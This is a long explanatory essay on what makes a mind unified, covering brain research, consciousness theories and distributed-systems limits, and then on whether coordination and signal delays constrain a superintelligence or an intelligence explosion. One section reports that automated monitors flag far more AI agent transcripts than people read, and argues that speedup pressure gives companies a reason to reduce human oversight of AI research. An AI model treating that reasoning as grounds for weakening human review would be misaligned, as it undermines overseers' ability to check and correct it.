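Global workspace theory holds that unity comes from broadcasting. Many specialized processes work in parallel, without awareness, and information from them competes for access to a shared workspace. When one piece of information wins, activity suddenly increases across a wide network, and the information becomes available to all the processes at once. This event is called ignition. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that words flashed too briefly to notice still activated visual areas, while words that people saw also activated the frontal and parietal lobes. However, the frontal activity might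 come from reporting a word rather than from being aware of it. The theory would also help explain why people have trouble making two choices at once, since the workspace holds little at a time.

### A test designed by rivals

The Cogitate consortium tried to avoid that problem. Supporters of workspace theory and supporters of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and neutral researchers ran the experiments. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain, whereas workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

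Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Some of the pictures were irrelevant to the participants' task. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

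They first asked where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using signals from prefrontal electrodes. Both theories allowed for this. But the prefrontal signals carried no detectable information about which way a face was turned, though participants could plainly see it. If there is a workspace in the prefrontal cortex, it may broadcast only part of what people experience.

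The next question was how a picture stays in awareness. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears, with the information stored silently in between. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but none recorded both. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen, as integrated information theory predicted.

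That theory did worse on communication between areas. It predicted fast, sustained synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief, slow synchrony, most of which arose because both areas were reacting to the same picture. They had few electrodes in the early visual areas, so they could have missed the predicted synchrony. A more exploratory analysis found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the time workspace theory predicted.

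In every trial, participants looked straight at a single picture. The study is therefore better evidence about how the brain keeps one thing in awareness than about how it joins information from distant parts. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) has since described a plan for similar tests in monkeys and mice. How the brain stays unified is not yet established, so engineers do not have an established method to copy.

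### A partition made by surgeons

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. This is the closest thing in neuroscience to cutting a network cable while the computers on both sides keep running. Roger Sperry studied these split-brain patients at Caltech and shared a 1981 Nobel Prize for what he learned about the two hemispheres, as Zaidel and Fabri (2024) recount in *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*.

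The classic experiments rely on the brain's crossed wiring. The left hemisphere receives the right side of the visual scene, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. The right hemisphere receives the left side and controls the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. When Joe saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog, but never a hot dog.

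Outside the laboratory, these patients seem ordinary and report feeling unchanged. Nearly all of those tested can combine some information across the two sides, such as whether two tilted lines would meet if extended. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the classic account more directly. Their two patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides, but they could report where things were anywhere in view, and often what they were, using either hand or words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

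Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that the hemispheres could be using other channels. Connections deep in the brain survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. One hemisphere might also cue the other, perhaps through a tiny movement of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Choosing among eight numbers takes only three bits, so a channel that carried very little information would be enough.

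Volz and colleagues also point out that dividing the brain can improve performance. In one experiment, split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the search display was divided between the two sides, while other people gained nothing. In another, patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains couldn't do. Volz and colleagues take these results as evidence for two separate streams of consciousness.

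Yet the bottleneck in choosing responses remained after the callosum was cut. In 1994 Pashler and colleagues gave split-brain patients two overlapping tasks, one for each hemisphere, and the second response was still delayed. The separated hemispheres seem able to look and remember independently, but not to choose actions independently. Responses may therefore be queued in deeper structures that both hemispheres share.

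De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. The answer matters for both theories that Cogitate tested, because each implies that the hemispheres should become separate conscious agents without massive communication between them.

### One centimetre of callosum

Results from more recent patients suggest that the connection can be very small. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) tested three patients with a fully cut callosum and one, B.T., who still had about a centimetre at the back. That part normally carries visual information, so the researchers expected B.T. to fail tests of touch. The table shows correct answers out of total attempts on tasks that needed both hemispheres.

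| Task | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on both sides match | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the same place on the other | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

B.T. passed every test. T.J. insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although the same hand could point to where someone had touched it. When her right hand couldn't copy a pattern of coloured blocks, she said something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then copied most of the patterns easily.

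The numbers are small, and in the naming task B.T. got only one more object right than N.R. But brain scans support the same conclusion. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that widespread coordination between the two hemispheres' activity persisted in patients who kept part of the callosum and broke down in those who kept none.

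B.T. also had about six years to recover, whereas earlier patients with a similar remnant failed some tests within months of surgery. In that time, his brain may have gradually rerouted its signals. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the remaining axons might carry abstract concepts instead of raw sensations. If so, his hemispheres would be cooperating while exchanging far fewer bits, as two halves of a machine can when they send summaries instead of the full contents of their memories.

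Bekir and colleagues count their fully split patients as evidence against Pinto's claim of unified control. The two groups may have tested different kinds of patients, and neither set of tests can show how many conscious subjects a brain contains. Even cutting the whole callosum leaves both hemispheres connected to the same body. A rarer operation, hemispherotomy, disconnects a diseased hemisphere from nearly everything, including the senses and muscles. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that such a hemisphere can maintain a pattern of coordinated activity normally seen in people at rest, but nobody knows whether the hemisphere experiences anything.

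### What carries over to a machine

The brain shows that a reasoner can act as a unit without a global clock, even though its parts are tens of milliseconds apart and sometimes mismatch what they perceive. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to cross between the temporal lobes, and in that time light travels 5,100 km through fibre. A machine that worked at the brain's pace could have two halves on different continents with no more delay between them than between a person's temporal lobes. If it worked a million times faster, the halves would have to be within about five metres of each other to keep the delay in proportion to its speed.

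A person also has only one body, which makes unity easier. The two hemispheres can't walk in different directions, and each can see and feel what the other has just done. This may be a major reason why split-brain patients behave normally in daily life. The tanker reasoner has many ships, and Amsterdam can turn one around without Sydney noticing. It would have to use messages for some of the coordination that a person gets from having one body.

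There is also no brain with much longer delays to compare with ours. A signal between hemispheres takes about two or three of the 10-millisecond steps in Sandberg's comparison. With nanosecond steps, the tanker reasoner would wait about 50 million times as many steps for each message as a brain does.

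## Proposals that define a mind's unity by timing and order

One mind might become several somewhere between a human brain and a fast machine spread over the Earth. To find that point, researchers need a definition of a single mind that they can compare with actual delays and distances. Three recent proposals offer such definitions for conscious experience, using ideas from distributed systems theory such as the order of events and the time messages take.

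### A stream of consciousness as a serial history

In *Is Consciousness the Brain's Consistency Model?*, the computer architect Nagarajan starts from global workspace theory and compares the workspace to a database that puts simultaneous writes into a single order. Many parts of the brain work at once, but only one result at a time wins access to the workspace, and the sequence of these results is the stream of consciousness.

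Computer architects specify consistency models with litmus tests, short programs whose possible results depend on the model, much like the "crossed claims" history. Nagarajan wants similar tests for consciousness that rely only on behaviour. His test for unity gives a system two unrelated tasks, each hard enough to need the workspace, and measures how well it does them separately and then together in the same amount of time. The result is the ratio

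*R* = *Q*<sub>dual</sub>/*Q*<sub>single</sub>,

where *Q* is the quality of the work. A parallel system should score about 1, and a system with a serial workspace should score far lower.

Nagarajan tried this with teams of small language models on 15 programming tasks. A team whose members took turns on a shared workspace scored 0.08, and a team that worked in parallel scored 0.25. A parallel control with the same computing power and no shared bottleneck scored 1.0. He reports that the results match the prediction, but 0.25 is far from 1, a gap he attributes to competition for computing resources. From that score alone, a tester would probably have concluded that the parallel team also had a serial workspace. The control helps to rule that out, but building a fair one requires knowing how the system works inside, which a purely behavioural test was supposed to make unnecessary.

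The test detects any serial bottleneck, and Nagarajan acknowledges that a simple software lock, which lets only one program use a resource at a time, would produce the same result. Split-brain patients would probably pass too, since they still have trouble choosing two responses at once. Researchers disagree about whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

A further test aims to detect something a lock can't imitate. It adds a monitor that reads each winning answer and can propose a replacement in the next round. Nagarajan predicted that this would help on hard tasks and do harm on easy ones, as when a skilled performer starts thinking about technique. Over 67 programming tasks, the ratio of accuracy with the monitor to accuracy without it followed the line

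*R* = 2.60 − 1.66*W*,

where *W* is the accuracy without the monitor. The line falls below 1 only when *W* is above 0.96, so the monitor did harm mainly on tasks the system nearly always solved anyway. On those tasks the ratio has almost no room to rise above 1, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Some of the downward slope would therefore appear with any change that occasionally altered an answer. The harm was clearer when the monitor replaced one of the workers, with ratios as low as 0 on some tasks and as high as 3 on hard ones.

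Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggested a dual-task test for a single language model. They were commenting on Anthropic researchers' discovery of a small set of internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report and use in many kinds of reasoning. When Claude had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately. About 25 concepts can be active in this set at once, though they seem to amount to around six distinct ideas. Human working memory typically holds three or four items. Bottlenecks evidently vary in width, and Nagarajan gives no value of *R* at which a system becomes a single stream.

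### A maximum diameter for one moment

*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* turns the idea of an integration window into a maximum size. Suppose a conscious moment consists of several ingredients, which are physical facts about different parts of a system, such as the firing of particular neurons. If those parts must influence each other within a window *θ*, and signals travel no faster than *v*, then the system's diameter *D* satisfies

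*D* ≤ *κvθ*,

where *κ* depends on which parts have to communicate. The proof is short.

1. Draw a link between any two sites that must exchange signals within the moment. A message and its reply both have to fit into *θ*, so at least one of them takes no longer than *θ*/2. The two sites are therefore at most *vθ*/2 apart.
2. Let *h* be the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two sites. No two sites can then be more than *h* × *vθ*/2 apart.
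3. Setting *κ* = *h*/2 gives the bound.

If every site has to communicate directly with every other, *h* is 1 and *κ* is 1/2. If they all communicate only with a central hub, *h* is 2 and *κ* is 1. With a window of 20 milliseconds and nerve signals at 10 metres per second, the maximum diameter is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 without one. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it would be within the limit only with a hub.

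Bennett also simulated 10 to 80 sites on a circle, adding small random delays to their messages. As the circle grew, the chance that every required exchange finished in time fell sharply. It reached 50% when *D*/(*vθ*) was between 0.86 and 1.00 with a hub, and between 0.41 and 0.50 when all sites communicated directly. These results are close to the theoretical limits of 1 and 1/2. But the simulation defines a moment as unified only if every exchange finishes in time, so it can't show whether a real mind would lose its unity at that size.

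The factor *κ* also makes the bound easy to get around. If the window is 200 milliseconds and a message and reply between Amsterdam and Sydney take 250, the tanker reasoner fails to meet the bound when the two halves must answer each other directly. If they instead communicate through a hub halfway between them, each gets a reply from the hub in 125 milliseconds and the reasoner meets the bound, although messages between the halves take as long as before. A chain of 100 links has a *κ* of 50, so the bound would allow a mind in which a signal took 50 windows to travel from one end to the other. The strictness of the bound therefore depends on which links are necessary under the chosen theory of consciousness.

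### Chord and Arpeggio

The bound also assumes that the ingredients have to interact. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) distinguishes two views of what a moment needs. On the view called Chord, all the ingredients must be present together at some instant. On the view called Arpeggio, each ingredient only has to be present at some time during the window.

Suppose a moment of the tanker reasoner has two ingredients, Amsterdam processing the report of a leak and Sydney processing the report of a sound hull. If Amsterdam finishes 10 milliseconds before Sydney starts, both ingredients occur within a window of 100 milliseconds, but never at the same time. This satisfies Arpeggio but not Chord. For ingredients *p* and instants *u* in the window, the difference is the order of two quantifiers:

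- Arpeggio: for every *p* there is some *u* at which *p* is true.
- Chord: there is some *u* at which every *p* is true.

*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* adds a requirement of two-way communication to Chord but not to Arpeggio. Under Arpeggio, the ingredients need neither coincide nor communicate, so the bound fails, and one ingredient could be in Amsterdam and the other near a distant star. The proof of the bound never uses the assumption that the ingredients coincide, so the limit disappears only because the communication requirement is missing. A theory that allowed a moment to be spread out in time but still required its parts to exchange signals would have the same maximum diameter as Chord.

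One argument for Chord is that Arpeggio is too permissive, since a river or an old rock might qualify as conscious given a long enough window and a free choice of ingredients. Bennett also cites evidence from the brain. Distant parts of the cortex synchronize when people notice a briefly shown image, but an unnoticed image can produce similar local activity without this synchrony. In dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain causes a strong local response that doesn't spread. But these findings are better evidence for communication between brain regions than for an instant when every ingredient is present. Bennett treats Chord as a working hypothesis.

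Under special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which events in a very large mind happen at the same time. An observer on a low satellite could disagree with one on the ground by up to about a microsecond over which events in Amsterdam and Sydney are simultaneous. This makes little difference if the ingredients last for milliseconds, but it could matter if they last for nanoseconds.

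### Primates, ants and data centres

Bennett used published estimates of how long signals take to cross between the hemispheres in 15 primates. For a typical axon, this time rises roughly as brain mass to the power 0.22. The exponent would be about one third if all the animals had equally fast axons and brains of the same shape. In four of the 15 animals, a typical signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross, so a moment that involves both hemispheres and depends on such axons needs a window longer than 25 milliseconds. Whether any brain is close to its maximum size depends on how long the window actually is, which can't be determined from these data.

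Ant colonies communicate mainly by walking and leaving scent trails, so their signals travel at about a centimetre per second. With a window of 50 milliseconds, the maximum diameter with a hub is half a millimetre, which is smaller than most ants. But scent trails and other properties of the whole colony can last for hours. If these are the ingredients, a window of 10,000 seconds allows a diameter of 100 metres, easily enough for a 10-metre colony. Bennett still doubts that colonies are conscious, because it isn't clear that such properties count as ingredients or that enough of them are present at once.

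A data centre may be only 100 metres across, and light travels about 4,000 km through fibre in 20 milliseconds, so size is not an obstacle for a language model running in one. The obstacle under Chord is that computers do much of their work in sequence. If a moment needs ten parts to be active at once and the hardware can activate only five at once, all ten are never active together. On a strictly sequential machine, even a moment that needs two parts active at once would be impossible.

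This argument depends on what counts as an ingredient. Bennett proves that Arpeggio is enough to satisfy Chord if every ingredient, once present, lasts until the end of the window. A chip that calculates ten values one after another and keeps them in memory has all ten at the end, so it satisfies Chord if the ingredients are the stored values but not if they are the acts of calculating them. It also isn't obvious which activity would make up one mind, because clusters of GPUs often interweave the work for many conversations, as Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*.

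### Round trips between essential parts

Sendall doesn't propose a theory of consciousness. He asks what follows for any theory that requires the parts of a mind to influence each other in both directions within a limited time. The theory first has to say which sets of parts are good enough to make up a unified mind. The smallest such set, all of whose parts can affect each other, is called a kernel. If Λ is the longest round trip between any two parts of the kernel and *τ* is the coherence window, the kernel remains unified only while

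Λ ≤ *τ*.

This is stricter than Bennett's bound with a hub, because every part must be able to get a reply from every other part. When signals travel in straight lines at the speed of light, it gives the same maximum as Bennett's bound with *κ* = 1/2.

Sendall's ceiling of 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> metres is a rounded value of *cτ*, the length of the whole round trip. His condition allows the parts to be at most half that distance apart, though the corrected distances still fall within his rounded range. Slower signals reduce the maximum further, as this table of the greatest distance between two parts shows.

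| Signal | 20 ms window | 100 ms window | 500 ms window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve, at 10 metres per second | 10 cm | 50 cm | 2.5 m |
| Light in fibre | 2,000 km | 10,200 km | 51,000 km |
| Light in a vacuum | 3,000 km | 15,000 km | 75,000 km |

Sendall's main example is a mind falling into a black hole. Once one part has crossed the event horizon, it can still receive signals from the parts outside but can't send any back. No kernel can then include parts on both sides, even though every part still works. If all the parts get inside intact, they can exchange signals again and may form a kernel there. A slow network can have a similar effect. With a window of 500 milliseconds, the tanker reasoner would pass on an ordinary day but fail if congestion raised its round trip to 600 milliseconds.

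This definition has the odd consequence that the redundancy that lets a large reasoner survive the loss of a site could count against its being one mind. A kernel is the smallest set that can make up a unified mind, so if Amsterdam and Sydney could each do so alone, each is a kernel and the two together are not, however fast the cable between them. Sendall takes more than one kernel as a sign that the theory hasn't settled which set is the mind, but on a theory that counts every kernel as a subject, there would be two minds here.

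### Choosing the window

Both size limits depend on how long the window is, which Sendall leaves to the theory of consciousness. Bennett argues that the window must be long enough for the required messages and, if the ingredients coincide because they persist, no longer than they last. For a brain 15 centimetres wide with a hub, signals at 10 metres per second and ingredients that last 50 milliseconds, these conditions put the window between 15 and 50 milliseconds. Settling on a particular length within that range still requires measurement.

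A machine's designers have more freedom, because they can decide how long it keeps its state unchanged. If the tanker reasoner updates its shared state only twice a second, the ingredients of a unified moment last long enough for Amsterdam and Sydney to exchange a message and a reply. The bound then limits only how often the reasoner can have unified moments. The result of Nagarajan's unity test also depends on how much time the tester allows. If the tester allows two hours, a strictly serial system that needs an hour for each of two tasks will finish both and score 1, like a parallel system.

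Even with an agreed window, a mind with unified experience might not act as one. The tanker reasoner meets Sendall's condition with a window of 500 milliseconds, yet its halves can send the ship contradictory orders before either receives a message from the other. Putting one site in charge would prevent this without shortening the round trip.

Dehaene and Naccache see less of a gap between experience and function, holding that being conscious of something is having it in the workspace, available for speech, reasoning and action. They expect critics to object that a machine could have such a workspace without feeling anything. They also suggest testing whether a suitably divided language model could have two workspaces that sometimes conflict, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. Whether or not the model experiences anything, researchers could vary the delay between its two halves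 and find the delay at which it starts giving two answers instead of one.

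## Arguments about whether these limits constrain a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than people at nearly everything. Whether the limits of distributed systems would hold it back is a separate question from whether it would be one mind, because a machine whose halves sometimes give different answers might still outthink every human organization. Some writers expect the speed of light or the difficulty of dividing research to hold it back severely. Others think a machine small enough to avoid most of these limits could still do almost anything that matters.

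### Conversation within 300 metres

Keith Henson, an engineer active in early transhumanism, argues in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. He imagines people who run as software, a million times as fast as a brain, and expects competition to push them towards the highest speed available. Signal delays would seem longer to them as they sped up. Three of the four signal delays he gives are too long, so the table also gives corrected values.

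| Round trip | Actual time at light speed | Felt time at a million-fold speedup | Henson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth, over the surface | 0.13 s | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| To the Moon | 2.6 s | 30 days | 2 months |
| To the far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years | 2,169 years |
| To a ship 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

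If minds are sped up a million times, two speakers must be within 300 metres of each other for a reply to arrive in what feels to them like two seconds. Henson fits 28 million minds onto the surface of a sphere 300 metres wide, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. Each further tenfold speedup makes the sphere a tenth as wide and cuts the population to a hundredth, so the sphere would hold only 2,800 minds at a speedup of 100 million. He sees the start of this clustering in stock trading, where firms move their computers closer to the exchange to save a few microseconds.

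The corrected delays still support his main point, that a society can't be both very fast and very wide if its members need to converse. But the two-second standard comes from telephone calls, and the parts of a mind may not need anything like a conversation. Readers of the essay also replied that a fast thinker could work on a thousand other projects while waiting. One reader, Tim Freeman, argued that small communities could keep founding new ones until they filled the universe, though as "squabbling fiefdoms". In that case the speed of light would limit unity without limiting the total amount of intelligence. The designer of a single mind could also run some parts slowly, which under Bennett's bound allows the whole to be larger.

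### How many researchers can help at once

Coordination may be a limit even inside one building. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, which then find even better algorithms. If these gains come faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress keeps accelerating, which is called an intelligence explosion.

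In most models of this loop, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI. Two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

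Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once, which depends on the tools for dividing their work and combining the results. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000. If a year later it has 100 million and can coordinate 20,000, its total workforce has grown a hundredfold but its useful workforce has only doubled. What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

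| How fast the ceiling rises | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of AI researchers | The usual model's prediction holds |
| More slowly than the supply, but faster than the technological frontier advances | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than the ceiling did. Past growth rates, the usual evidence for an explosion, may therefore be a poor guide to a world with plenty of researchers.

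AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by making each one more intelligent. Developers might eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though copies of today's models have much the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

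Nobody has measured the ceiling. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, and finding the point at which more agents stop helping. The accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying whether past improvements work independently, in which case researchers could have found them all at once, or build on each other, in which case they probably had to come in sequence. Until someone does this work, the argument is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including forecasts that it will be slow.

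### A bet against Amdahl's law

The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* is a prominent example. It estimates how long human researchers would take to reach each milestone on the way to superintelligence without AI help or more chips, then divides by the speedup expected from AI. People would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 to get from there to general superintelligence. The expected speedup is 25-fold at the first of these three milestones, 250-fold at the second and 2,000-fold at the third. Even if the speedup rose only at the milestones, the 114 years of work would take about 14 months.

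In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman objected that such speedups in AI research require nearly all of the work to get faster. For a 2,000-fold speedup, less than 0.05% of the original work can stay at human speed. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the total, so research can't become more than 100 times as fast.

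Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast's milestones already rule this out. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the best people at every activity that would otherwise be a bottleneck. The AI researchers are also both more numerous and faster than people. If each works at 30 times human speed, the ten slow activities take a thirtieth as long even when extra copies don't help, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

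Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI reached each milestone. But if the milestones demand so much, AI might take longer to reach them. Newman still doubted that companies could achieve such speedups with a nearly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts.

Limited computing power is probably the stronger objection, because an experiment that needs a week on a cluster still takes a week however fast the researchers think. Greenblatt answered that better researchers would choose better experiments. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of a given amount of computation as the median one, and that a sufficiently superhuman AI might get 100 times as much as the best. Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because a good researcher can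 reduce the number of steps needed. But nobody knows whether the gains continue that far beyond the human range.

### When people are the slow part

Figures from Anthropic give some idea of how the law applies in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the company's reports that it had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that sessions with Claude are waiting for human input around 80% of the time. An infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only a fifth, compared with four fifths if the waits were removed. The effect on the whole company is smaller, because one person can supervise several sessions at once.

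They also cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from Anthropic's internal AI systems. Doubling the rate of improvement is a modest gain for 30,000 agents, but it doesn't show how well agents can coordinate, because people still set most of the direction and the agents share a limited number of chips.

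Thomas Kwa, also of METR, applied bottleneck reasoning to a reported rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project still needs coding and other work in the same proportions, then even instant coding could only double their code output. A larger rise would mean the proportions have changed, perhaps because people now try out more ideas in code. One reader of Kwa's analysis reported doing this and finding good ideas about as often as before.

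Models of automated research give similar results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the pace of progress, however productive AI becomes at the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

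A company can remove this kind of bottleneck by taking people out of the work. Cutting their share of the original work from 2% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 50-fold to 100-fold, and each further percentage point cut raises it by more than the last. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing review and major decisions over to AI for this reason. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. The serial fraction of AI research therefore depends partly on how much human oversight companies choose to keep, and Amdahl's law gives them a reason to reduce that oversight.

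### The time round the loop

Even with no people involved, each round of self-improvement takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can shoot up to infinity, as it does in some models.

Suppose an AI's capability *A* starts at 2 and grows at a rate of *A*<sup>2</sup> per month. If it improves continuously, *A* becomes infinite after half a month. If it improves once a month, adding *A*<sup>2</sup> each time, *A* goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over four months. This is faster than exponential growth, but *A* is always finite. In general, if round *n* of improvement takes time *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the sum *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … is finite and capability keeps rising without limit.

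In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each doubling makes the AI researchers responsible for the next one twice as fast. The later doublings then take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. Any minimum time per doubling breaks this pattern. Training a model involves a long chain of steps, which is the source of the latency wall, and new chips take time to manufacture.

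Ord's theorem allows very rapid change. Even with monthly rounds, capability in the example grows more than a million-fold in four months. A minimum delay rules out infinite growth, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects, but capability could still rise enormously within a year.

### Why a small or loose mind might be enough

The simplest reason to discount these limits is that a superintelligence needn't be very large. A complete frontier model can fit in one rack, and light crosses a large data centre in a microsecond. A signal between the two halves of a human brain takes about 25 milliseconds. A mind that filled the data centre would therefore have to think 25,000 times as fast as a person before signal delays limited it as much as they limit a brain. If switches and software raised the delay to 10 microseconds, it would still have to think 2,500 times as fast.

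Gwern makes a broader case in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, partly in reply to the technologist Ramez Naam, who had argued that most real problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence would soon stop helping. Gwern replies that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every large set of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An AI can also use better hardware, buy more of it, or change the problem into one it can solve.

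Small advantages can also add up. By the standard chess rating formula, the best program of 2016 would have had an expected score of 94% per game against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as the chance of winning each game, the program would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. By the same reasoning, a distributed mind only has to coordinate somewhat better than its rivals, and human organizations also have long delays. Gwern's argument works less well against the limit set by the speed of light, because approximation can reduce the number of messages a plan needs but can't make them arrive sooner.

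Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a collective superintelligence, a kind that needs little unity. It consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. It does best on problems that divide into parts its members can solve and check separately. Bostrom's definition allows loose or tight integration, and he suggests that a collective might become a single mind if it became integrated enough. On this view, a system could be superintelligent without acting as one mind, though some problems would be harder for it to solve.

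### One reasoner at three scales

A large mind could also combine tight and loose unity. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg proposes a hierarchy in which fast subsystems form a slower whole. The whole could deal with the outside world at a comfortable pace, even if the world seemed frozen to the individual subsystems.

Suppose the tanker reasoner begins in one data centre, spreads around the Earth and later adds a site on the Moon to manage cargo landings. Suppose also that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and that deciding takes no time. The table counts decisions that each depend on the one before and need a reply from the farthest part.

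| Scale | Greatest distance | Round trip | Agreed decisions per second | One-nanosecond local steps per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 300 m | 2 microseconds | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Planet | 20,000 km | 133 ms | 7.5 | 133 million |
| Earth and Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 s | 0.39 | 2.6 billion |

Over fibre, the planetary rate falls to about five decisions a second, the same as for a person who takes 200 milliseconds to choose each response. For each decision that sites on the Earth and Moon make together, the sites on Earth could make about 19 among themselves, and a single data centre could make more than a million.

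These are rates for a chain of decisions. If the decisions don't depend on one another, the reasoner can have many in progress at once, and the capacity of its links becomes the limit. It can also keep most decisions local:

| Who decides | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|
| One data centre | Steering a ship, landing a cargo craft, interpreting sensor readings |
| The sites on Earth | Assigning the last dry dock, dividing the Earth fleet's budget |
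| Earth and Moon together | Replacing the program that every site runs, spending a shared emergency fund |

The landing craft has to be under local control, because a craft descending at 20 metres per second falls about 50 metres in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to travel from the Moon to Earth and back. The delay matters less for the shared fund, since a business can usually wait 2.6 seconds to decide how to spend its reserves. The reasoner could avoid even that delay for most purposes by letting the sites on Earth decide alone. Each decision would reach the Moon 1.3 seconds later.

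Heat may make a large machine even less unified. Sandberg considers a machine that cools only by radiating heat from its surface, so its maximum radius depends on how much heat each cubic metre produces. Running it at about 3% of its original speed cuts the heat per cubic metre to a thousandth, which lets the radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Each internally synchronized part can then be about 32 times as wide, because signals have longer to travel during each step. But the whole machine is a thousand times as wide, so although it does far more computation in total, it is divided into around 32,000 times as many such parts.

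### What the disagreement turns on

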